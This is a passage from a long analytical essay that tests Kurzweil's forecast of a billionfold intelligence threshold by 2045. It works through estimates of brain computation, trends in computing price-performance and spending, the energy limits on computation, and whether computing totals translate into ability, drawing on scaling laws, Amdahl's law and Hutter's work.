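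*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations per firing and 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. Those firing rates are the fastest that a neuron's recovery time allows, so the calculation has the same flaw as Kurzweil's 200 signals a second. With Carlsmith's average rates, it would give roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. A second calculation in the paper, based on how much information the brain stores, gives 6.2 × 10^18.

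Kurzweil has moved toward lower numbers. In his questions and answers from 2005, he acknowledged that some estimates were a hundred times lower than his own. In his 2012 book, he used a different method to reach about 10^14 calculations per second. He multiplied 3,000 calculations for each cycle of a pattern-recognizing unit in the cortex by 100 cycles a second and 300 million units, which gives 9 × 10^13. On the radio in 2024, he mentioned a trillion calculations per second, which is another hundred times lower. He was talking about what human beings can do, so he may have meant only the useful part of the brain's work.

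### What the choice does to the threshold

The table shows how the estimate for one brain changes the totals. The fourth column replaces Kurzweil's ten billion people with today's population of about 8.3 billion. The last column uses the formula from his appendix, with ten billion people and $1 trillion of yearly spending.

| Cps per brain | All humanity, ten billion people | Billionfold threshold | Threshold with 8.3 billion people | Year the formula reaches the threshold for ten billion |
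|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^24 | 10^33 | 8.3 × 10^32 | 2044 |
| 10^16 | 10^26 | 10^35 | 8.3 × 10^34 | 2049 |
| 10^19 | 10^29 | 10^38 | 8.3 × 10^37 | 2055 |

Using the actual population brings the formula's threshold date forward by only about two months. The brain estimate affects the totals much more. They differ by a factor of 100,000 between the top and bottom rows, but the formula's dates for those rows are only eleven years apart. If computing power per dollar doubled every eighteen months, the dates would be 25 years apart.

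With the lowest brain estimate in the table, 10^14, Kurzweil's formula agrees with his date of 2045 for the billionfold threshold. But with that estimate, the formula also implies that the new machines built in a single year would match all human brains combined by about 2020, over a decade earlier than he forecast.

### What would settle the figure

Some of the disagreement is about facts that neuroscientists could find out. Better measurements of how many connections the brain has and how often neurons fire would narrow the estimates that multiply the two. Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest simulating small brains at several levels of detail, to see how much a program can leave out before the behavior changes. If a model of single neurons exchanging signals behaved just like one that included every protein, there would be no need to simulate the proteins.

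Such experiments would show how much computation is enough for a program that works like a brain, but a program that works differently might need far less. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. An engineer can work out how many bricks would do the same job, but can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is equivalent to without knowing what the comparison is for.

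Mental arithmetic shows how far apart the possible answers are. A person multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their head uses a vast number of neural signals over several minutes, whereas a computer needs a single operation. The brain's computation during those minutes could reasonably be counted as one operation or as all the operations needed to simulate the neurons, and no measurement of the brain could show which count is correct.

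The figure depends on which functions are counted. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and in some reported cases their intelligence is only mildly affected, although their movement often suffers. An estimate that covers only writing and reasoning could perhaps leave out the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, but one that includes surgery and playing the violin could not. Kurzweil makes a similar choice when he uses 10^16 instead of 10^19, because he counts what it takes to match a person's abilities but not what it might take to preserve that person's memories and personality. By his estimates, that choice alone changes the total for all humanity by a factor of a thousand.

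## Has computing grown as the forecast requires, and could it be powered?

Kurzweil's date depends much more on how fast computing grows than on how much a brain computes. About half of his forty-year forecast period has passed, so much of that growth is on record. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second, the capacity of one human brain, around 2023, so that prediction can now be checked too.

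### What a dollar buys

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. The two figures agree, since doubling every sixteen months for eighteen years gives an increase of about 11,600-fold. Under his 2005 formula, however, price-performance should have doubled every twelve months and risen about 220,000-fold over the same period. It therefore rose only about a twentieth as much as he forecast.

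The shortfall in the level of computing is larger. In *AI escape velocity*, a 2024 conversation at the venture-capital firm Bessemer, Kurzweil said the latest machine on his chart was a Google computer that performs 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. At that price, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10^14 cps in 2023, about one-eightieth of what the formula gives. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows the gap to a factor of about fifty. The formula reaches 1.3 × 10^14 cps in 2017, so on Kurzweil's own data computing was six years behind schedule after eighteen years.

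In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil later credited a recent Nvidia chip with half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is 5 × 10^14 cps for $1,000, still less than a fortieth of what the formula gives for 2024. The main text of his 2005 book made a less demanding forecast of 10^17 cps for $1,000 in the early 2030s. If computing per dollar doubled every sixteen months from the Google machine's level, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2036.

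### What counts as a calculation

Google's machine is probably the TPU v5e, a chip for neural networks released in 2023. It performs 393 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so at 130 billion per dollar it would cost about $3,000. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. The older standard for such comparisons is 32-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about seven digits and needs much more circuitry.

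Graphics processors (GPUs) perform many calculations at once and now do much of the computing for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses only 32-bit arithmetic so that old and new chips are comparable. Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* shows that the best GPUs rose from roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022. This hundredfold gain in fourteen years means performance per dollar doubled about every 25 months.

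Kurzweil's faster growth seems to come partly from a change in the type of machine. If 130 billion is 11,200 times the 2005 figure, his 2005 computer performed about 12 million calculations per second per dollar. The best GPU of 2008 was about forty times better, which suggests that he switched from ordinary processors to parallel ones at some point after 2005. Buyers did get that gain, but they can make the switch only once. Gains from lower precision are also limited, because engineers have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and even 4, and they can't go below one.

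Counting these operations is fair, because neural networks run well on 8-bit numbers, and a neuron's signals are hardly accurate to seven digits either. But Kurzweil's formula already assumed the simple kind of calculation that neural networks use, so its shortfall can't be justified by pointing to these chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, avoids the problem by multiplying each operation by the number of bits it handles. It also averages over the AI chips people bought instead of picking the best one. On this measure, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Doubling every sixteen months would require growth of 68 percent a year, just above that range.

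Price-performance barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so an estimate based on three years of data could easily change with the next generation of chips. But a longer comparison gives a similar estimate. Epoch calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, or a doubling about every 21 months.

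At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on chips bought an average of 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Counting an 8-bit operation as eight bit-operations, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, whereas the formula gives 1.1 × 10^17. The average chip therefore fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 600, or nearly 400 after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's high profit margins account for some of the gap. Google's TPU v6e provided about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average, though Epoch prices it at what Google pays its suppliers.

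### A straight line or an accelerating one

The economist William Nordhaus has assembled a much longer record, going back to calculation by hand. His earlier study, *The Progress of Computing*, finds that computing improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War. From 1940 to 2002, computing power per dollar rose by close to 50 percent a year. This looks more like one large acceleration than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

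Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, extends the series to 2014 and reports that the cost of a computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year. He presumably means that computing per dollar grew by about 53 percent a year, which matches his earlier result and implies a doubling every twenty months. A 53 percent annual fall in cost would amount to 24 orders of magnitude since 1940, but the entire scale of his chart covers only sixteen.

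| Series | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 2005–2023 | 12 months |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | 2005–2023 | 16 months |
| Nordhaus | 1940–2014 | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, average AI chip bought | 2023–2025 | 20 months |
| Ponce, best GPUs at 32 bits | 2008–2022 | 25 months |

Growth looks slower in other periods. AI Impacts found that, up to early 2017, the computing power per dollar of hardware near the top of the range for value was growing only tenfold every twelve years. The measured rate depends on which machines and years are chosen, but none of these records shows the doubling time that the formula required.

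Kurzweil's recent descriptions of his chart also fit steady growth. He told Bessemer that the trend was "an absolute straight line" and that price-performance had increased by the same amount every year for eighty years. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line means a constant doubling time. His figures for 1939 and 2023 imply an average doubling time of about nineteen months. The sixteen months since 2005 is slightly shorter, but this is a much smaller change than the fall from three years to one that he reported in 2005.

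A sixteen-month doubling time for price-performance is a serious problem for the 2045 date. If $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 and that rate continues, $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain in about 2031 and of all human brains in about 2076. Spending of $1 trillion a year, a billion times as much, would therefore reach the billionfold threshold in about 2076. Raising the budget to $10 trillion would bring that date forward by little more than four years.

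The evidence favors the constant doubling time that Kurzweil used in 1999. He told the Computer History Museum that a billionfold gain would come within 25 years, but at one doubling every sixteen months it would take 40 years.

### S-curves and successor technologies

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, questioned the extrapolation in the early 2000s, long before these data were available. He argued that people had restated Moore's law so often, for transistor counts, speed and price, that it was no longer a single testable claim. He also found the history of chips much less regular than the law suggested. The irregular progress of AI chips since 2023 is consistent with his finding, although short-term irregularity doesn't rule out a steady average over decades.

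Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with growth curves, objected that exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-curve. On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the rate is still 99 percent of what it was at the start, so a forecaster would barely notice the slowdown. But a quantity that starts out doubling every year goes from 1 percent of the ceiling to half of it in under seven years. The lily pads in Kurzweil's example also follow an S-curve, because they have to stop doubling once they cover the lake.

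Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over when the old one slows down, so a series of S-curves can add up to a long exponential. He still expects another to take over when transistors reach their physical limits.

Kurzweil is right that the decline of one technology need not end the trend, and Modis's argument does not establish where the ceiling for computing lies. But the years since 2005 have not really tested Kurzweil's reply, because engineers have kept the trend going with better integrated circuits, more parallel processing and lower precision. AI companies are not using the three-dimensional molecular circuits that he expected to replace flat chips. Four past changes of technology are also rather few to support a law, particularly when the next technology has to arrive before the current one reaches its limit.

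A forecast by Nordhaus is a small example of how extrapolation goes wrong. In 2016 the fastest supercomputer performed 93 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and Nordhaus wrote that supercomputers would reach 10^18 by 2017 if their speeds kept growing by 82 percent a year. That rate gives 2020, and the first machine known to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test, Frontier in Tennessee, did so in 2022.

### How much computing the world has

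The world's total computing capacity has grown faster than price-performance because companies have spent much more on chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit operations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the H100 at about 15,800, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Dividing by eight gives about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second.

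Epoch AI put the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. That is about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, or four million human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of one brain's capacity. By the same measure, the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 equaled about 640 brains. The 2026 total is 2,500 times short of the 10^26 calculations per second (cps) that Kurzweil assigns to all human brains combined, and 2.5 trillion times short of 10^35 cps, the billionfold level in his forecast.

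Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Quarterly additions grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Operations per second may understate the gain in useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. The larger figure takes account of memory and communication between chips, which often determine how fast a model runs. Kurzweil's threshold, however, is measured only in calculations.

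### Spending

Kurzweil was more accurate about spending. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips add up to $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. If spending kept rising by 63 percent a year, as it did in 2025, annual spending on AI chips alone would pass $1 trillion in 2029.

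Spending may already have passed it under a wider definition. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* cites an estimate of $1.5 trillion in revenue for semiconductor makers in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. The estimate is second-hand and includes chips for cars and phones. Some of the increase also reflects higher prices, which add no computing capacity. The same newsletter notes that memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier.

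Spending accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. With a budget of $1 trillion, the formula predicts about 10^26 cps of new hardware in 2026. If the stock tripled to around 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, companies added about 13 million that year, or 2.6 × 10^22 cps. The formula's figure is about 4,000 times higher. Lower spending explains a factor of five, and nearly all the rest comes from hardware delivering less computing per dollar than the formula assumes.

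### When the stock would reach 10^26 and 10^35 cps

The table projects the stock forward from 4 × 10^22 cps in March 2026. It counts one 8-bit operation as one calculation, rates every chip at its peak speed and assumes constant growth. It leaves out ordinary computers and chips that wear out.

| Growth of the stock | Reaches 10^26 cps | Reaches 10^35 cps |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 2032 | 2050 |
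| 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate | 2034 | 2057 |
| Doubling every sixteen months | 2041 | 2081 |
| 49 percent a year | 2045 | 2097 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate of the average growth rate of total capacity since 2022. The last row shows roughly what happens if companies stop increasing their spending and capacity grows only because chips get cheaper. To reach 10^35 cps by mid-2045, total capacity would have to grow 4.4-fold every year for nineteen years.

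Kurzweil's threshold refers to the computing capacity produced in a single year, which reaches a given level slightly later than the total stock does. The delay is about half a year at the recent growth rate and under two years if capacity doubles every sixteen months. Counting ordinary computers would bring the dates forward by a similar amount. If the general-purpose capacity that Hilbert and López measured in 2007 had kept growing by 58 percent a year, it would be about 4 × 10^22 instructions per second in 2026. Including it would double the total, but a doubling takes only nine months at the recent rate.

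At the recent rate of growth, computing would match all human brains in the mid-2030s, only a few years later than Kurzweil forecast. He deserves some credit for this, although he expected cheaper chips to account for most of the growth, and it was mainly extra spending that kept the total close to his schedule.

But spending can't keep growing like this for long. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing requires spending to rise by about 68 percent a year. Starting from $196 billion in 2025, spending would reach about $20 trillion in 2034, around a sixth of the world's present economic output, and would exceed that entire output by 2038. So the 2057 date for 10^35 cps is realistic only if chips start getting cheaper much faster or the economy grows explosively.

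AI could conceivably bring this about by designing much better chips, which a projection from past trends would not predict. That would support Good's account of self-improving machines more than Kurzweil's curve. Energy limits would still apply, whether machines or people designed the chips.

### The power needed for 10^35 cps

Landauer's minimum of about 3 × 10^−21 joules for each erased bit applies to computers as well as brains. Erasing a memory cell that might hold a 0 or a 1 reduces its two possible states to one. Physics requires a matching increase in disorder in the surroundings, which occurs as the cell releases heat.

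If each calculation erases one bit, 10^35 cps needs about 3 × 10^14 watts. That is about fifteen times the rate at which the world uses energy, which is about 2 × 10^13 watts, including the fuel for cars, heating and factories. This is not impossible, since about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth. But one bit per calculation is a very generous assumption. Ordinary circuits discard many intermediate results, and if each calculation erased 1,000 bits, the computers would need more power than all the sunlight reaching Earth provides.

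Actual chips are far from this limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, drawing 1.9 billion watts. That is about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and other overheads. At this efficiency, 10^35 cps would take 6 × 10^22 watts, more than 300,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Engineers will certainly improve on this, but the minimum energy conventional chips need per operation is well above Landauer's limit. They lose energy by switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leaking current. In 2023, Anson Ho and two colleagues at Epoch estimated from these losses that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, using 4-bit numbers. The estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for the billionfold threshold to be feasible.

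| Efficiency | Operations per joule | Power for 10^26 cps | Power for 10^35 cps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computers in 2025 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^13 watts | 6 × 10^22 watts |
| A human brain at 10^16 cps | 5 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^11 watts | 2 × 10^20 watts |
| Estimated limit for conventional chips | 4.7 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^10 watts | 2 × 10^19 watts |
| Landauer's limit, one bit per calculation | 3.5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^5 watts | 3 × 10^14 watts |

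Matching all human brains, at 10^26 calculations per second, looks feasible in the long run. At the estimated efficiency limit of conventional chips, it would take 20 billion watts, about what the world's AI chips already use if OpenAI's are typical. Doing it by 2034 would be much harder. By OpenAI's figures, its computers did about a third more work per joule each year between 2023 and 2025. If that continued until late 2034, matching all human brains would still take about 5 trillion watts, more than the average output of all the world's power stations in 2025.

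Reaching the billionfold threshold would take more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth, even with conventional chips at their efficiency limit. If such chips used as much energy as the world does now, they could perform about 10^29 calculations per second, roughly a thousand times the total for all humanity.

Kurzweil's newer claim would take less power to fulfil. A millionfold gain for each of ten billion people would require 10^32 cps. At Landauer's limit, that would take 3 × 10^11 watts, a small fraction of present energy use. With the best conventional chips, it would take about 2 × 10^16 watts, or a thousand times present use.

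### Kurzweil's answers on energy

At a conference in Barcelona in March 2025, Kurzweil told an interviewer that he expected the problem of AI's rising demand for energy to "go away over the next few years". He pointed to more efficient models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and to the human brain, which uses very little energy. In his talk at the conference, he also said that Earth receives 10,000 times as much energy from sunlight as it needs.

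These are reasonable answers about AI in the near future, but they don't help with 10^35 cps. An efficient model saves power by doing the same job with fewer calculations, which makes the threshold less relevant but doesn't reduce the power needed to reach it. Ten billion brains use about 200 billion watts, so even at the brain's efficiency, a billion times their capacity would take 2 × 10^20 watts, over a thousand times the sunlight reaching Earth.

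Computers in space could collect more of the Sun's light. At the efficiency of OpenAI's machines in 2025, 10^35 cps would need about one part in 7,000 of the Sun's total output, but the collectors would have to cover an area hundreds of thousands of times the size of Earth's disk. Kurzweil also places the spread of intelligence into the universe in a later epoch than the merger of humans with machines.

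His 2005 book offers a better answer, reversible computing, which could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, so some information about them has been lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information in its outputs to recover the inputs.

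A computer built from such gates would soon fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how to get rid of them without erasing them. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer and then runs every step backward until its memory returns to its starting state, so only the copy takes up new space. Kurzweil acknowledged that correcting errors would still use some energy, but he thought the savings could be enormous.

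No known physical law prevents a computer from performing 10^35 cps on a modest amount of power, but reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly. In a simple model, running a circuit ten times more slowly cuts the energy lost in each operation to a tenth, but requires ten times as many circuits to perform the same number of operations per second. At 10^35 cps, reducing the energy use of the best conventional chips to the world's present energy use would require a millionfold saving, and so about a million times as many circuits. Kurzweil's forecast also requires computation to become vastly cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with needing so much more hardware for each calculation per second.

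Reversible computing has moved from theory to small test chips. In 2025 the startup Vaire Computing reported that one of its chips had recovered part of the energy used by a simple circuit. But the AI industry still runs on conventional hardware. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the other chip designers in Epoch AI's sales data account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and none of them sells a reversible processor.

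## Can brains and machines be added on one scale, and does ability grow with the total?

Even if companies made new hardware capable of 10^35 calculations per second (cps) in a year and found the power to run it, Kurzweil could still be wrong to call the result a billion times as intelligent as humanity. His claim assumes that calculations in brains and chips can be measured on one scale, and that ability grows in proportion to the total.

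### Which calculations count

Kurzweil estimates that a one-kilogram rock performs 10^42 calculations per second (cps), because its roughly 10^25 atoms store at least 10^27 bits and each bit changes state about 10^15 times a second. That is ten quadrillion times his total for all human brains, but the only useful calculation he suggests for the rock is timing its fall when dropped, which he rates at about 1 cps.

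Kurzweil counts only the computation that does something useful. Under what he calls the equivalence principle, if two methods give the same result, the more laborious one gets credit for only as much computation as the simpler one needs. He therefore credits a brain with 10^16 calculations per second, not the 10^19 needed to simulate every neuron.

The rule is sensible, but Kurzweil doesn't apply it to the machines of 2045. He counts their full capacity, whatever software they run. This could make a large difference. In his own example of production planning, better algorithms brought a 43,000-fold improvement. Under the equivalence principle, a computer still running the 1988 program in 2003 would therefore be credited with only 1/43,000 of its original capacity, even though its hardware was unchanged.

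For most tasks, nobody knows what the simplest method is. Around 1960 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes about n² steps, as the method taught in school does. Within a week of hearing this, the student Anatoly Karatsuba found a method that takes only about n^1.58. For numbers with ten thousand digits, this reduces 100 million steps to about two million. Under Kurzweil's rule, the credit for such a multiplication would have had to fall more than fortyfold as a result.

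Sales records therefore can't establish the total, because it also depends on the best software available. If researchers wrote a program that did everything a brain does on 10^13 cps, Kurzweil's rule would reduce the total for all humanity from 10^26 to 10^23 cps. Machines that switched to the new program could do the work of a thousand times as many people as before, so the world might pass the billionfold threshold without any new chips.

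If we apply the rule to both sides, the ratio becomes the number of people whose work the machines could do, divided by ten billion. This is much more meaningful than a ratio of two hardware totals, but it depends on what machines can do, which we can't determine from a chart of computer prices.

### How quickly software improves

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 because of better methods. The 95 percent confidence interval is roughly five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, five-year-old methods need about 180 times as much computation as current ones.

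This is a better answer to the energy problem than any Kurzweil has offered. If the halving continued from 2026 to 2045, about 3 × 10^26 cps with 2045's methods would achieve as much as 10^35 cps with today's. Conventional chips near their efficiency limit could supply that with a small fraction of the energy the world uses now. However, the confidence interval for the nineteen-year gain runs from 80,000-fold to 50-trillion-fold. It is also a large assumption that researchers will keep finding such improvements for another two decades.

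*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) used experiments on small models and a survey of earlier work, but could explain less than a hundredfold improvement over that period, whereas previous estimates implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the missing improvement seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation, above all the transformer, which replaced older networks. A calculation made with new methods may therefore be worth ten old ones in a small project and thousands in a large one, so no single ratio can convert a total of old calculations into new ones.

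The amount of computation used in training has also been a poor guide to the ability of the best current models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. By Kurzweil's figures, one brain would take about 320 years to perform 10^26 operations, and all of humanity would take one second. Yet humanity does not produce the equivalent of a new Claude model every second, because ten billion brains are not working on one problem.

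### Adding ten billion brains

Kurzweil's total of 10^26 cps adds up human brains as if they formed one computer, but people can exchange information only very slowly. Speech conveys about 40 bits a second, so a brain running at 10^16 cps carries out some 250 trillion calculations for every bit spoken. An Nvidia H100 chip can exchange up to 900 billion bytes a second with other chips, or about one bit for every 300 calculations. A task that requires constant communication could therefore run well on a room full of chips but be unworkable for a crowd of people with far more total capacity.

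People also duplicate one another's abilities and knowledge. Each uses a great deal of computation to see, walk and understand speech, and most know much the same facts. If one person in a room can answer a question, nine more who know the same answer can only confirm it. Confirmation is useful when people make different mistakes. For example, if 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time.

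If 101 copies of one program are each right 60 percent of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority is also right only 60 percent of the time. Kurzweil regards easy copying as a great advantage of machines, and it is one when a copy has learned something the others need. But a total that counts millions of copies in full counts the same knowledge millions of times.

Division of labor, by contrast, may let a group do things that the sum of its members' abilities would not predict. No single person could design and build an airliner, but thousands of specialists can. The world's population has grown about fivefold since 1900, from 1.6 billion to 8.3 billion, so by Kurzweil's method human computing capacity has also grown about fivefold. Human scientific and technical ability has surely grown much more than that, because people now have better knowledge, tools and institutions,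 which his figure of 10^26 does not include.

Kurzweil's total is therefore a reasonable measure of how much mental work people do separately, but a poor measure of what they can achieve together. It could overstate their ability to solve a problem that one person must hold in mind, and understate their ability to solve one that a well-organized industry can divide among many people.

### Work that can't be divided

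For machines, a standard formula shows how much a task gains from more processors. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, the speedup is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and one hour of that work can't be divided among processors, a billion processors would finish the other 99 hours' work almost instantly, but the job would still take an hour. It can run at most 100 times faster, however many processors there are.

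| Share of the work that can't be split | Speedup with 1,000 processors | Speedup with a billion processors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 500 | 1,000 |
| One part in a million | 999 | 999,000 |
| One part in a billion | 1,000 | 500 million |

If even a billionth of a task has to be done in sequence, a billion processors finish it only about half a billion times faster than one. Other tasks can be divided almost completely. A studio can render each frame of a film on a different machine, and a chemist can use a million processors to test a million molecules. Searching for a proof also divides well if a computer can check each attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts run at once have a 95 percent chance of producing a proof.

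Amdahl's argument also has a good general reply. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. A weather service that gets a machine a thousand times as powerful divides the atmosphere into smaller cells, rather than producing the same forecast in a few seconds. If the extra work can be split efficiently among processors and the sequential part stays the same size, almost all the new capacity is useful.

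Training a language model is one such case. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) calculates that developers with a billion times as much computation should make the model nearly four million times as large and have it process about 145 times as much text at each step, while less than doubling the number of steps. Later research favored smaller models and more text. The basic finding still helps Kurzweil's case, because developers could use an enormous increase in computing capacity without waiting a billion times as long, but it does not show how much better the resulting model would be.

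### What a billionfold increase does to errors

Researchers usually measure a language model's progress by how well it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.3 for 10 percent. The average error over all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the text is called the loss.

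Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion adjustable connections, and found that the loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. Each doubling of computation reduces the loss by only about 3.4 percent. A thousandfold increase leaves 71 percent of the original loss, a millionfold increase leaves half, and a billionfold increase leaves 35 percent. With a billionfold increase, a model that started with a loss of 3 would end at about 1.06, and the probability it typically gives to the correct next token would rise from 5 percent to about 35 percent.

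*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that nearly all the later studies it surveys get an exponent near 0.05 when they fit this simple formula. But the formula can't hold forever, because it implies that enough computation would make any text perfectly predictable, even a stranger's phone number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual correction, L = L∞ + AC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is computation, A and α are constants, and L∞ is a floor that no amount of computation can remove. If the floor were 1.7 in the example, even infinite computation would leave more than half of the original loss.

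By this measure, a billion times as much computation makes a model at most about three times as good, which is a strong reason not to read Kurzweil's ratio as a ratio of intelligence. The extra computation could still achieve a lot, because a small reduction in error can make a large difference to what a model can do.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing H steps is p^H, so the longest task it can complete with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore raises the length it has an even chance of completing from about 69 steps to about 693.

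They also tested models on a deliberately easy task. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then repeatedly named words from the list and asked for a running total. Most models answered the first question almost perfectly. But when they had to reply without reasoning first, even the best model tested this way fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 rounds. Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though the small ones could also do a single step. The models also became more likely to make mistakes after seeing their earlier ones, which the formula does not allow for. Letting a model reason before answering largely removed this effect, and GPT-5, the best reasoning model of the time, managed more than 2,100 steps.

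The formula alone does not show that a billionfold ratio would produce a large gain in ability. If errors per step fell exactly as the loss does, from 1 percent to 0.355 percent, the model would go from 69 steps to about 195, which is less than three times as many. For a larger gain, the errors that matter for a task have to fall much faster than the average loss, which is possible. Suppose that only one token in a thousand tests whether a model can solve a certain kind of equation. If the probability the model gives to the right answer rises from 1 percent to 99 percent, it has acquired the skill almost completely, but its average loss falls by less than 0.005.

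A small drop in a language model's loss, or prediction error, can accompany large gains in ability, but it doesn't let researchers predict which abilities will improve. Kurzweil needs some relation between computation and ability to get from a billionfold more computation to a billionfold more intelligence. In the best-measured relation in AI, a billionfold increase in computation cuts the loss by a factor of about three, and researchers still largely have to test a model to learn how that affects any particular skill.

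### Hutter on more computation and more intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks what the extra computation would be used for. He imagines a society of simulated people running on computers that keep getting faster. If everybody and everything in their world speeds up by the same factor, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. An outsider would see events in the simulation become incomprehensibly fast, but nobody in it would have become more intelligent.

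If the society instead used the new capacity to add more people, each individual would be as limited as before. Hutter accepts that a larger population may produce more inventions per year, and that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part.

He is more optimistic about speeding up minds while their surroundings stay the same, because they would have more time to think before each decision. Even then, there may be a limit to how much they can learn from the information they have. The limit is obvious in some worlds, such as tic-tac-toe, which a child can learn to play perfectly and no computer can play better.

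For the real world, Hutter uses a formal measure he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg, which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Scores always lie between zero and one. An ideal agent called AIXI, which no real computer could run, would get the highest possible score. On this scale, nothing can be a billion times as intelligent as a person unless people score below one billionth. Hutter doubts that people are near the top, but says he can't rule it out.

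The ratio also depends on the scale. Hutter imagines rating chess programs by a number I that equals 1 for perfect play, and then converting the ratings to 1/(1 − I). Both scales rank the programs in the same order. Suppose a program improves from 0.5 to one two-billionth below 1. Its rating roughly doubles on the original scale, but on the converted scale it rises a billionfold, from 2 to 2 billion. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but adds that a tiny advantage might decide everything in a contest between nearly perfect players.

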